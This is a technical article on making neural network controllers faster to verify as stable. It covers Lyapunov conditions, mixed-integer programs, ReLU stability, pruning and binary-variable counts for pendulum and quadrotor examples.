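# Making neural network controllers faster to verify with stable ReLUs, pruning and small networks

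## Proving that a neural network controller is stable

A neural network controller is a neural network that reads the current state of a machine and outputs the next command to its motors. Engineers train such controllers for robots, drones and vehicles, often by reinforcement learning, and many of them do well in simulation. But simulations cover only the starting states that were tried, and a safety-critical machine needs a guarantee of stability, which means that it will end up at a chosen goal state from every starting state in a known set.

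One way to prove stability is to write the question as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem whose solution either proves stability or gives a state where the proof fails. Solving it can take a long time because the solver may have to consider both the on and off settings of every neuron that can switch, and each such neuron doubles the number of combinations. Training can reduce the number of switching neurons and so make the proof faster, but the controller usually performs somewhat worse.

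### The closed loop

A digital controller acts at fixed intervals, so time comes in steps. Write $x_t$ for the state at step $t$, $\pi$ for the controller, and $f$ for the dynamics, meaning the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the command. Together they form the closed loop

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t)).$$

*Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) calls this a neural feedback loop. The loop is harder to analyse than a network on its own because the network's output affects its next input, so any slack in an estimate of that output compounds from step to step.

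The standard example is an inverted pendulum, a weight on a rod that a motor at the pivot must hold upright. Its state has two numbers, the angle $\theta$ from upright and the angular velocity $\omega$, and the command is a torque $\tau$. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use a 0.15 kg weight on a half-metre rod, steps of 0.05 seconds and a torque limit of 6 newton-metres. With those values the dynamics are

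$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 0.05\,\omega_t, \qquad \omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + 0.05\,\frac{0.736\sin\theta_t + \tau_t - 0.1\,\omega_t}{0.0375}.$$

Without a torque, the pendulum falls. If it starts at rest 0.1 radians from upright, one step gives it an angular velocity of about 0.1 radians per second away from the goal, and the next steps increase it. The controller has to choose $\tau_t = \pi(\theta_t, \omega_t)$ so that the angle and angular velocity both go to zero.

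### Lyapunov conditions and the region of attraction

Nobody can follow every trajectory to its end. The usual proof instead relies on a Lyapunov function, an idea from Aleksandr Lyapunov's work of 1892. This is a function $V$ that gives each state a number, rather like height in a bowl whose lowest point is the goal. Take the goal to be $x = 0$, and choose a verified region, a bounded set of states (usually a box around the goal) over which to check $V$. The Lyapunov conditions are:

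- $V(0) = 0$, so the function is zero at the goal;
- $V(x) > 0$ for every other $x$ in the verified region;
- $V(f(x, \pi(x))) - V(x) < 0$ for every $x \neq 0$ in the verified region, so the function falls at every step of the closed loop.

The last condition turns a statement about the infinite future into one about pairs of consecutive states, which makes it possible to check by optimization. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) require the slightly stronger condition that $V$ falls by at least a fixed fraction of its value at each step. The state then converges exponentially fast.

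*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A point in the plane moves by $x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1\,\pi(x_t)$, and the controller is $\pi(x) = -x$, so each step multiplies the state by 0.9. The function $V(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ therefore drops to 81% of its previous value at each step, and all three conditions hold everywhere.

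Verifying a region does not prove that every state in it leads to the goal, because a trajectory may leave the region, and nothing has been checked outside it. For the pendulum, Ledesma Martin and Pauli verify a box in which $\theta$ and $\omega$ each lie between −12 and 12. From $\theta = 11.9$ and $\omega = 12$, the next angle is 12.5, outside the box, whatever torque the controller applies.

The remedy is to keep only a sublevel set of $V$, the states in the verified region where $V(x) \leq c$ for some $c$. Because $V$ falls at every step, a trajectory that starts at or below $c$ can never rise above it. In continuous time it would be enough to choose $c$ below the lowest value of $V$ on the boundary of the box, since a continuous path has to cross that boundary to leave. In discrete time the state can jump over the boundary and land further out, where $V$ may be low again. Yang and colleagues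 point out that earlier work missed this. They include *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* by Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) in that criticism, which seems unfair because its procedure does deal with the jump.

That procedure, which Ledesma Martin and Pauli also use, starts by finding a larger box that contains every state reachable in one step from the verified region. Let $c^*$ be the lowest value of $V$ in the shell between the two boxes, and let $c$ be any positive number below $c^*$. If a state in the verified region has $V \leq c$, its successor has a smaller $V$, which is therefore also below $c^*$. The successor is in the larger box but can't be in the shell, where $V$ is at least $c^*$, so it is in the verified region with $V \leq c$. The same argument then applies to each later step.

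The trajectory must also converge to the goal, not just stay inside the set. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) includes the classical proof. The values of $V$ along the trajectory keep falling and cannot go below zero, so they approach some limit. If that limit were positive, the trajectory would stay at least some fixed distance from the goal. The states in the set that are at least that far away form a closed, bounded set, on which the drop in $V$ per step has a positive minimum. Enough drops of at least that size would take $V$ below its limit, which is a contradiction. The limit is therefore zero, and because $V$ is zero only at the goal, the trajectory converges to it. A set of starting states with this guarantee is called a region of attraction.

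The method is conservative. In the example of the moving point, the verified region is the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate. Every state in the square converges, but the largest sublevel set inside it is the disc of radius 1, which excludes the corners.

Numerical solvers also cannot verify the drop in $V$ very close to the goal, where it shrinks to zero and they cannot distinguish it from rounding error. Wu and colleagues exclude a tiny box around the goal from the check (less than 0.007% of the verified region for their pendulum) and prove that trajectories still reach this box in finite time. Ledesma Martin and Pauli do the same and acknowledge that this does not prove convergence to the goal itself.

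### ReLU networks are piecewise affine

Checking the Lyapunov conditions over infinitely many states is feasible because of the kinds of neurons the networks use. A ReLU, the most common kind, computes $\max(0, y)$, where its input $y$ is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. It leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A leaky ReLU computes $\max(y, cy)$ for a fixed $c$ with $0 \le c < 1$, so it multiplies negative inputs by $c$.

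Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, every layer becomes an affine function, that is, a linear function plus a constant. A chain of affine functions is also affine, so the whole network is a single affine function for each on/off pattern. The network is therefore piecewise affine, and the state space splits into pieces, one for each pattern that actually occurs. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with three ReLUs that read two inputs. Each ReLU switches along a line in the plane, and the three lines cut the plane into seven pieces. There are seven rather than eight because no input turns all three ReLUs off.

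Checking a Lyapunov condition on a single piece is a routine linear problem, but there can be too many pieces to check one at a time. Huchette and colleagues describe a network with one input and $L$ layers of four ReLUs each that has $4^L$ pieces, which is more than a million at ten layers. The check also involves more than the controller. The difference $V(f(x,\pi(x))) - V(x)$ contains the controller once, the Lyapunov network twice, and the dynamics, which Dai and colleagues replace with another leaky ReLU network to keep everything piecewise affine.

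### Mixed-integer programs and branch and bound

A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear function subject to linear constraints, and solvers handle even large ones quickly. In a mixed-integer linear program, some of the variables must also be whole numbers. In a Lyapunov check, these are binary variables, each 0 or 1 depending on whether one ReLU is off or on, and linear constraints tie the ReLU's output to its input in either case. The program maximizes the violation of a Lyapunov condition over the verified region. If the maximum is zero or less, the condition holds throughout the region. Otherwise, the maximizing state is a counterexample.

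Letting the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1 turns the program into a linear program, called its LP relaxation. The relaxation is easy to solve, but it allows neuron outputs that the real network cannot produce. For example, a ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to 1 outputs 0 when its input is 0, but the relaxation of the standard encoding allows any output from 0 to 0.5. The optimum of the relaxation is therefore at least as large as the worst violation, and the difference between them is the relaxation gap.

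Commercial solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX close the gap by branch and bound, which *Machine Learning Augmented Branch and Bound for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Scavuzzo, Lodi and colleagues, 2024) describes in general form. In a Lyapunov check, the solver first solves the LP relaxation. If even this overstated violation is not above zero, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver picks a binary variable with a fractional value and creates two subproblems, one with the variable fixed at 0 (ReLU off) and one with it fixed at 1 (ReLU on). It solves the relaxation of each, discards any subproblem that has no solution or whose bound shows that it cannot contain a violation worse than the worst already found, and splits the others again. If all the binaries in a relaxed solution are whole numbers, the solution corresponds to a real state, and a positive violation there is a counterexample.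 Solvers also add cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the relaxation without excluding any true solution.

The subproblems form a tree. If the bounds never let the solver discard a subproblem early, the tree grows until every combination of zeros and ones has its own leaf. With $n$ binary variables, that is $2^n$ leaves, so each extra variable doubles the number. Ten variables give about a thousand leaves, twenty about a million, and thirty about a billion.

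This worst case does occur. *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2021) reports a family of integer programs for which every branch-and-bound tree has at least $2^n/n$ leaves. But the same paper mentions classes of random integer programs whose trees usually stay small, and *Solving Mixed Integer Programs Using Neural Networks* (2020) also notes that many trees are small in practice. The number of binary variables is therefore best treated as setting an upper limit on the work. How far below that limit the work stays depends largely on the relaxation gap, since tight bounds let the solver discard subproblems sooner.

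### Training with a verifier in the loop

A controller and a Lyapunov function trained in the ordinary way rarely pass the check. Joint training therefore alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner adjusts the weights of both networks by gradient descent until the Lyapunov conditions hold on a finite set of sampled states. The verifier then solves the mixed-integer programs over the whole verified region. Any counterexamples are added to the training set, and the learner runs again. The loop ends only when the verifier finds no violation, so any controller and Lyapunov function it returns are proven to meet the conditions throughout the region. Dai and colleagues also tried a variant without a training set, in which the learner directly reduces the worst violation the solver found.

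The verifier has to solve its programs again in every round because the weights have changed and the previous result doesn't apply to the new networks. When Ledesma Martin and Pauli trained pendulum controllers alongside plain ReLU Lyapunov functions, they needed 5.4 rounds on average, and each round required solving a separate program for every cell in a partition of the verified region. Solve time therefore limits the whole method. Dai and colleagues identify it as their speed bottleneck, and it also limited how accurately they could model the dynamics. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the network that approximated the dynamics had an error about a hundred times larger than in their other examples, because a more accurate network would have been too big for the solver.

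Some methods call the solver less often or not at all. Wu and colleagues first search for counterexamples by gradient descent and run the mixed-integer program only if that finds none, which cut the total time on the pendulum from over 300 seconds to about 8. Yang and colleagues drop mixed-integer programming altogether and verify the finished networks by propagating linear bounds through them layer by layer. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) extends this kind of bound propagation to continuous-time systems. A proof that uses mixed-integer programming still requires solving the program at least once, so the number of binary variables still matters.

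### Stable and unstable ReLUs

A ReLU needs a binary variable only if its input can be both positive and negative over the verified region. Suppose a neuron in a pendulum controller has the input $2\theta + 0.5\,\omega + 3$, and the verified region is the box where $\theta$ and $\omega$ both lie between −1 and 1. The input then stays between 0.5 and 5.5, so the program can replace the ReLU with the identity. If the constant is −3 instead of 3, the input stays between −5.5 and −0.5, and the program can replace the ReLU with zero. If the constant is 1, the input ranges from −1.5 to 3.5. The neuron is then on for some states and off for others, so the program needs a binary variable to cover both cases.

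Let $l$ and $u$ be pre-activation bounds, meaning that a neuron's input stays between $l$ and $u$ for every state in the verified region. A ReLU is stable if its input never changes sign over the region, which the bounds establish when $l \geq 0$ or $u \leq 0$. A ReLU with $l < 0 < u$ is unstable. The number of binary variables left in the program therefore equals the number of unstable neurons (Tsay, 2026, *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*).

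This definition depends on the computed bounds, so a neuron that never switches still counts as unstable, and still needs a binary variable, if the bounds are too loose to rule out switching. It also depends on the region. Doubling the sides of the box in the example makes the input of the first neuron range from −2 to 8, so the neuron becomes unstable although no weight has changed.

The idea of training for stable ReLUs comes from image recognition. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) wanted faster proofs that small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's answer. Their proofs cover a small box around one image, whereas a controller must be verified over a range of operating states. They expected a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs,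 all unstable. If so, network size alone does not reliably predict verification time. A designer can reduce the number of unstable ReLUs in three ways. The first is to add a penalty to the training loss that pushes each neuron's bounds to one side of zero, as Xiao and colleagues did for classifiers and Tsay did for surrogate models, which are networks that replace a complicated function inside a larger optimization problem. The second is pruning, which sets weights to zero or deletes whole neurons, removing some ReLUs and narrowing the bounds on others. The third is to start with a controller and a Lyapunov function small enough that few ReLUs could be unstable.

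## The Lyapunov check as a mixed-integer program, and where its binary variables come from

The number of binary variables a stable ReLU saves depends on which network it is in. In the formulation of Dai and colleagues, which later work on joint training extends, the controller network accounts for less than a fifth of the binary variables in the program that checks the decrease of $V$, while the two copies of the Lyapunov network account for about half or more.

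### Encoding one leaky ReLU

Take a leaky ReLU with input $y$, output $w = \max(y, cy)$ and pre-activation bounds $l < 0 < u$. The big-M encoding describes it with four linear inequalities and one binary variable $\beta$:

$$w \ge y, \qquad w \ge cy, \qquad w \le cy + (1-c)\,u\,\beta, \qquad w \le y - (1-c)\,l\,(1-\beta).$$

If $\beta = 1$, the last inequality becomes $w \le y$. Together with $w \ge y$, this forces $w = y$, and then $w \ge cy$ can only hold if $y \ge 0$. If $\beta = 0$, the third inequality becomes $w \le cy$, so $w = cy$, and $w \ge y$ can only hold if $y \le 0$. In each case, the remaining inequality excludes nothing as long as $l$ and $u$ are valid bounds. Modellers traditionally used a very large constant $M$ to make it this loose, hence the name. An ordinary ReLU is the case $c = 0$.

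A very large constant would still give a correct program, but a slow one. When the solver lets $\beta$ take any value between 0 and 1, the largest output that the inequalities allow an ordinary ReLU is

$$w = \frac{u\,(y - l)}{u - l},$$

which is the straight line from the point $(l, 0)$ to the point $(u, u)$. At $y = 0$ the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows $-lu/(u-l)$. Widening the bounds from −1 and 1 to −10 and 10 raises this excess from 0.5 to 5. For a leaky ReLU the excess is smaller by the factor $1-c$. Loose bounds therefore do harm in two ways, since they make more ReLUs count as unstable and they also weaken the relaxation for each one that does.

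### The dynamics, the controller and its limits

Dai and colleagues first simulate the machine from many states with many commands, and fit a leaky ReLU network $\phi_{\text{dyn}}$ to the results. Write $\tau$ for the command, which may consist of several numbers, and $\tau^*$ for the command that holds the machine at the goal $x = 0$ (for a quadrotor, the thrust needed to hover). The dynamics in the program are

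$$x_{t+1} = \phi_{\text{dyn}}(x_t, \tau_t) - \phi_{\text{dyn}}(0, \tau^*).$$

Subtracting the constant ensures that the goal is a resting point even though the fit is imperfect. The proof is exact for the fitted network, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the machine itself. For the 3D quadrotor, $V$ always fell along trajectories simulated with the network, but it could rise along trajectories simulated with the equations of motion, although the quadrotor still reached the goal.

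The controller is another leaky ReLU network, $\phi_\pi$, followed by a clamp that keeps each command within the limits of the motor:

$$\pi(x) = \text{clamp}\big(\phi_\pi(x) - \phi_\pi(0) + \tau^*,\ \tau_{\min},\ \tau_{\max}\big).$$

A clamp is piecewise affine too, and two ordinary ReLUs reproduce it:

$$\text{clamp}(a) = \tau_{\max} - \text{ReLU}\big(\tau_{\max} - \tau_{\min} - \text{ReLU}(a - \tau_{\min})\big).$$

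Suppose the limits are −6 and 6 and the network outputs 8. The inner ReLU gives 14, the outer one receives 12 − 14 = −2 and gives 0, and the command is 6. If the network outputs −10, the inner ReLU gives 0, the outer one gives 12, and the command is −6. Each command therefore adds at most two binary variables. A controller whose output bounds stay inside the limits needs neither, but it never uses the motor's full power.

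### Why the Lyapunov function has a 1-norm

The Lyapunov function combines a third leaky ReLU network with a simpler term:

$$V(x) = \phi_V(x) - \phi_V(0) + |Rx|_1.$$

Here $R$ is a matrix that training adjusts, and $|\cdot|_1$ is the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Subtracting $\phi_V(0)$ ensures that $V(0) = 0$. The 1-norm term is there to make $V$ positive away from the goal. The goal most likely lies inside one of the network's linear pieces, and a linear function that is zero at the goal and rises on one side of it falls on the other. In one dimension, if the network part is $0.3x$ near the goal, it is negative just to the left of the goal. Adding $0.5|x|$ gives $0.8x$ on the right and $0.2|x|$ on the left, so $V$ is positive on both sides.

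This works only if $Rx$ is nonzero everywhere except at the goal, which means $R$ must have full column rank. Dai and colleagues build $R$ from fixed orthonormal matrices and a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries stay positive, so $R$ keeps full column rank during gradient descent.

The absolute value of an entry $a$ with bounds $l < 0 < u$ also needs a binary variable, because $|a| = 2\,\text{ReLU}(a) - a$ bends at zero as a ReLU does. The norm therefore adds one binary variable per row of $R$.

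### The two maximization problems

Solvers cannot handle strict inequalities, so Dai and colleagues replace $V(x) > 0$ by the requirement that $V(x) \ge \epsilon_1 |Rx|_1$ for a chosen $\epsilon_1$ between 0 and 1. They prove that this gives nothing away: if some piecewise affine function satisfies the strict version, a scaled copy of it satisfies the other. The verifier then solves two programs over the verified region $\mathcal{B}$:

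$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{B}}\ \epsilon_1 |Rx|_1 - V(x), \qquad\qquad \max_{x_t \in \mathcal{B}}\ V(x_{t+1}) - (1-\epsilon_2)\,V(x_t).$$

The left-hand program maximizes the violation of positivity, and the right-hand program maximizes the violation of the required decrease by the fraction $\epsilon_2$ per step. Both objectives are zero at the goal, so neither maximum can be negative. The proof succeeds when both maxima are zero.

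Positivity takes less computation to check than decrease, since its program contains neither the controller nor the dynamics. Some designs of $V$ guarantee positivity, which makes that program unnecessary. Ledesma Martin and Pauli pass the network part of $V$ through one more ReLU before adding a 1-norm, which makes $V$ positive away from the goal whatever the weights are. Wang, Andersson and Tron (2024), in *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search*, build $V$ from piecewise linear functions that increase along every ray from the goal, so they too solve only the decrease program. They compared this design with the network design of Dai and colleagues on four small systems, with both sized to have similar numbers of ReLUs. Training time fell from 97.2 to 24.3 minutes for an inverted pendulum and from 45.1 to 4.8 minutes for a vehicle following a circular path, but only from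 74.8 to 57.2 minutes for a cart-pole. Since the ReLU counts were similar, fewer binary variables in the decrease program cannot explain much of the gain. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the smaller space of functions that training has to search.

### Counting the binary variables

Dai and colleagues list the hidden layers of all their networks but do not total the binary variables. The sums below come from that list. They assume that $R$ is square, with one row per state variable, and that no neuron is stable, so they are upper limits. The pendulum has two state variables and one command, the 2D quadrotor has six state variables and two commands, and the 3D quadrotor has twelve and four.

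| Part of the decrease program | Pendulum | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics network | 5 + 5 = 10 | 7 + 7 = 14 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Controller network | 2 + 2 = 4 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 16 + 8 = 24 |
| Clamp | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Lyapunov network, present state | 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 | 10 + 10 + 4 = 24 | 16 + 12 + 8 = 36 |
| Lyapunov network, next state | 16 | 24 | 36 |
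| 1-norm, present state | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 1-norm, next state | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| **Total** | **52** | **88** | **148** |

The Lyapunov network and the norm appear twice because the objective contains both $V(x_t)$ and $V(x_{t+1})$. The terms $\phi_V(0)$, $\phi_\pi(0)$ and $\phi_{\text{dyn}}(0, \tau^*)$ are constants, so they need no binary variables. Under the same assumptions, the positivity program has 18, 30 and 48 binary variables.

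The controller network supplies 4 of the 52 binary variables for the pendulum, 10 of the 88 for the 2D quadrotor and 24 of the 148 for the 3D quadrotor. The two copies of the Lyapunov network supply 32, 48 and 72. A stable neuron in the Lyapunov network can therefore remove two binary variables, while one in the controller removes one. A stability penalty on the controller alone targets the smaller of these two groups. For the pendulum, even a controller with no unstable neurons, which would be an affine function followed by a clamp, would only reduce the total from 52 to 48.

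Training cannot remove all of the rest. The dynamics network is already fixed when joint training starts, so its ReLUs could only become stable through a penalty during the earlier fitting or through a smaller verified region. The entries of the norm change sign at the goal, which always lies inside the region, whatever $R$ is. The solver doesn't strictly need the binary variables of the present-state norm, because that norm enters the objective with a minus sign and the maximization pushes it down to its true value anyway. The next-state norm has a plus sign and does need them. The networks that joint training can change account for 36 of the pendulum's 52 binary variables, 58 of 88 for the 2D quadrotor, and 96 of 148 for the 3D quadrotor.

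### Computing the bounds

Whether a neuron really costs a binary variable depends on $l$ and $u$. Interval bound propagation finds them for a whole network in a single pass. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie in a box with centre $m$ and radius $r$, where $r$ holds half the width of the box in each coordinate. If the layer has weights $W$ and constants $b$, then

$$\hat m = Wm + b, \qquad \hat r = |W|\,r, \qquad l = \hat m - \hat r, \qquad u = \hat m + \hat r,$$

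where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying the ReLU to $l$ and $u$ gives the box for the next layer, and the calculation repeats.

For example, a neuron might have input $2x_1 - x_2 + 2.5$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between −1 and 1. The box has centre $(0, 0)$ and radius $(1, 1)$, so $\hat m = 2.5$ and $\hat r = 2 + 1 = 3$. The input's bounds are −0.5 and 5.5, so the neuron is unstable. For an ordinary ReLU, the upper inequalities of the encoding are $w \le 5.5\beta$ and $w \le y + 0.5(1-\beta)$.

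This neuron is nearly always on. Its input is negative only in a triangle at the corner where $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 1$, which covers 1/64 of the box, but the neuron still needs a binary variable. Raising the constant from 2.5 to 3 would move the bounds to 0 and 6 and make the neuron stable.

These bounds are exact in the first layer, because each input varies independently over the box. In deeper layers they are usually too wide. Suppose the first layer also has a neuron with input $2x_1 - x_2 + 3.5$, and a neuron in the second layer receives the output of this new neuron minus that of the earlier one. The two outputs rise and fall together, so their difference always lies between 0.5 and 1, and the second-layer neuron is always on. Interval arithmetic treats the outputs as independent, with ranges of 0.5 to 6.5 and 0 to 5.5, so its bounds for the difference are −5 and 6.5. The program then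 contains an unnecessary binary variable for the second-layer neuron. Linear programs can give tighter bounds, but they require more computation before the main solve.

Smaller input boxes can also reduce the number of binary variables. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compute new bounds for each cell of their partition, so a neuron may need a binary variable in some cells but not in others. In the half of the example box where $x_1 \ge 0$, the first neuron's bounds are 1.5 and 5.5, so it needs no binary variable. In the other half, they are −0.5 and 3.5, so it still needs one. Splitting the box makes each program easier to solve but increases the number of programs.

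### The same neuron in the two copies

The two copies of the Lyapunov network share weights but take different inputs. The present-state copy takes states from the verified region, and the next-state copy takes the states the closed loop can reach from there in one step. The set of reachable states has a different shape and often extends beyond the region, so the same neuron can have different bounds in the two copies.

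Suppose a point moves by $x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1\,\pi(x_t)$ with $\pi(x) = -x$, the verified region is the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, and a Lyapunov neuron has input $2x_1 - x_2 + 3.2$. In the present-state copy of the Lyapunov network, the neuron's bounds are 0.2 and 6.2, so it is stable. For the next state, interval arithmetic adds the range of $x_t$, −1 to 1, to the range of $0.1\,\pi(x_t)$, −0.1 to 0.1, and gets a box from −1.1 to 1.1 in each coordinate. The neuron's bounds in the next-state copy are then −0.1 and 6.5, so it is unstable there and saves only one binary variable across the two copies.

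In reality, each step shrinks the state to 90% of its size, so the next state lies between −0.9 and 0.9 and the neuron never switches in either copy. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the state and the command as unrelated, even though the controller computes the command from the state. With tighter bounds, a neuron can also be unstable in the present-state copy but stable in the next-state copy. This happens if the neuron's constant is 2.8, which gives bounds of −0.2 and 5.8 in the present-state copy and a true range of 0.1 to 5.5 in the next-state copy.

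The mismatch can be much larger for a real machine. In the pendulum of Ledesma Martin and Pauli, the angle and angular velocity both lie between −1 and 1, and the torque can reach 6 newton-metres in either direction. If nothing more is known about the torque, the angular velocity after one step of 0.05 seconds can be anywhere between about −9.7 and 9.7. The next-state box is then almost ten times as wide as the present-state box in that coordinate, and many neurons that are stable in the present-state copy will probably be unstable in the next-state copy. The clamp limits the mismatch, because the torque range can't exceed the motor limits however loose the bounds inside the controller are.

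A training penalty meant to eliminate both of a Lyapunov neuron's binary variables must therefore use two sets of bounds for that neuron. The second set depends on the controller and the dynamics.

### Why the check is hard near the goal

Far from the goal, a good Lyapunov function decreases enough at each step that even a loose relaxation can prove the decrease. If $V$ falls by 0.19 at some state, a relaxation that overestimates the change by 0.1 still shows a decrease of 0.09, and the solver can discard the subproblem. This margin shrinks near the goal. For the moving point with $V(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the drop per step is 0.19 at a distance of 1 from the goal, but only 0.000019 at a distance of 0.01. At the goal, the true optimum is zero, so any slack in the relaxation gives a positive bound and leaves the proof unfinished.

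The slack depends on $l$ and $u$, which must hold over the whole verified region, so it does not shrink along with the drop. A neuron with bounds of −0.5 and 5.5 can contribute an error of up to 0.46 (times the weights that follow it) even at states very close to the goal. The solver has to remove such errors by fixing binary variables one at a time.

At the goal, every entry of the next-state norm is zero, so its binary variable can take either value. While that variable is free, the relaxation allows the entry to be positive. A solver that only splits, without cutting planes or recomputed bounds, must therefore go through every combination of signs. With this encoding, its tree has at least $2^n$ leaves around the goal for $n$ state variables, which is 4 for the pendulum, 64 for the 2D quadrotor and 4,096 for the 3D quadrotor. Stable neurons cannot lower this minimum, but they do reduce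 the work at each leaf.

Since their encoding is exact, Dai and colleagues can in principle reach a maximum of zero once the solver has fixed enough variables. Rounding error prevents this in practice, so they accept a maximum on the order of $10^{-6}$. Ledesma Martin and Pauli instead replace the true dynamics with linear upper and lower bounds in each cell, so some slack can remain even after every ReLU is fixed. This is another reason to leave a small neighbourhood of the goal out of the check, as they do.

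Other verifiers have the same problem. In continuous time, *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) attributes it to inequalities whose two sides both vanish at the goal, so that points arbitrarily close to the goal look like counterexamples. *LyZNet* (2024), a software tool for learning Lyapunov functions, has to work around false counterexamples near the goal, which the solver dReal returns because its interval analysis is conservative. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) allows the change in $V$ to be slightly positive, with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ in its sample code. This lets the check finish, but the check no longer proves that $V$ falls close to the goal.

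A separate argument can prove convergence inside the excluded neighbourhood. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) uses an analytical bound near the goal and a solver for the remaining states. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) relies on the closed loop being a single linear function on the piece around the goal. It excludes a box small enough to fit inside that piece and proves convergence there by checking that the eigenvalues of the linear function have magnitude below 1. In one of its examples, the box extends 0.0172 from the goal in each coordinate. The worst state that the solver found outside the box lay on its edge, where $V$ fell by only $7 \times 10^{-7}$.

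### Solving these programs is the bottleneck

Dai and colleagues call scalability the biggest challenge of their approach. They attribute the solver bottleneck to the number of binary variables, which grows linearly with the number of neurons. The 3D quadrotor's 148 binary variables have about $3.6 \times 10^{44}$ combinations, so the method depends on the solver examining only a tiny fraction of them.

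In their tests on fairly small verified regions, the variant of joint training that collects counterexamples took 8.4 seconds on average for the pendulum and 948 seconds for the 2D quadrotor, and had not finished after five days for the 3D quadrotor. The variant that directly reduces the worst violation took 224 seconds, 1,005 seconds and 65.7 hours for the same three systems. These times include the gradient steps and all the rounds of solving, and the number of state variables also rises from one system to the next, so they do not isolate the effect of the binary variables.

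The size of the region also affects the run time. Both variants finished within a few minutes on a pendulum box of $0.4\pi$ by 2, but needed up to three hours on a box of $2\pi$ by 10. Wider pre-activation bounds probably explain part of the difference, but a controller for the larger box is also harder to learn, and the paper does not separate the two effects.

Li and colleagues argue that mixed-integer methods scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors, and that they suit only relatively shallow networks with ReLU-type activations. They promote a competing verifier in their tutorial, but their argument is consistent with the table above, where the largest controller has 24 neurons.

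### Formulations without a Lyapunov network

If most of the binary variables come from the Lyapunov function, one remedy is to choose a function that needs none. Chen and colleagues use a quadratic function $V(x) = x^\top P x$ with a positive definite matrix $P$, so positivity holds automatically. Their systems are piecewise affine, meaning they follow one of several affine rules depending on the state. The program then has one binary variable per controller ReLU and one per rule, so making a controller neuron stable removes a much larger share of the binary variables than it does in Dai and colleagues' program.

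But the objective is now quadratic and not concave, so the problem is nonconvex even with all the binary variables fixed, and the solver must also split the ranges of continuous variables. This was manageable with small networks. For a pendulum that can touch an elastic wall, with 40 ReLUs in the controller and two affine rules, the search for $P$ took ten rounds and a total of 9.9 seconds of solver time. The controller was fixed beforehand rather than trained jointly with $P$.

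A single quadratic function is less flexible and may certify only a small set of starting states. Chen and colleagues therefore tried a piecewise quadratic function of the present state and the next one. It certified a larger region, but checking that it decreases requires two steps of the closed loop, and so two copies of the controller. Solver time for the same pendulum rose from about 1 second per round to about 14, for a total of 124.2 seconds over nine rounds, although the region being checked was also larger. Because the controller appears twice, each stable neuron in it can save two binary variables.

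Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, verify a network without learning a Lyapunov function. They train the network to imitate a controller that is known to be stable but is slow to run. The slow controller uses model predictive control, which chooses each command by optimizing a forecast of the next several steps. A mixed-integer linear program then finds the largest difference between the two controllers' commands over the region. If the original controller can tolerate disturbances at least that large, the network is also guaranteed to bring the state into a small set around the goal, where a simple linear controller can take over. For an electrical power converter and a network with two layers of 50 neurons, the largest difference was 0.073, and the original controller tolerated disturbances of up to 0.1.

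This program needs one binary variable for each neuron of the controller, two for each command that has limits, and one for each inequality in the forecasting problem. The converter has two state variables and one command, each with upper and lower limits, so a ten-step forecast has at least 60 inequalities. Changing the network does not reduce that number. Schwan and colleagues also give a direct Lyapunov check that uses the optimal cost of the forecast as $V$, but it has a nonconvex quadratic objective, as does the method of Chen and colleagues.

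When they varied the size of the imitating network, the time to find the largest difference grew exponentially with both the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer. They recommend deep, narrow networks because depth adds more expressive power per neuron than width. This advice doesn't account for differences in how much time each neuron adds. Interval bounds tend to loosen from layer to layer, so a deep network analyzed with them may have a larger share of unstable neurons than a shallow one of the same size.

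## How few switching ReLUs a controller and a Lyapunov function need

A designer who wants a fast proof should still not make every ReLU stable. A stable ReLU acts as a linear function over the verified region, so if all the ReLUs in a controller are stable, every layer is affine there and so is the whole network. Since the controller must output the holding command $\tau^*$ at the goal, all that remains is

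$$\pi(x) = \tau^* + Kx,$$

where $K$ is a matrix of constant gains. Engineers can compute a linear controller like this without a neural network. The aim is therefore to keep the few unstable ReLUs that the task needs and remove the rest.

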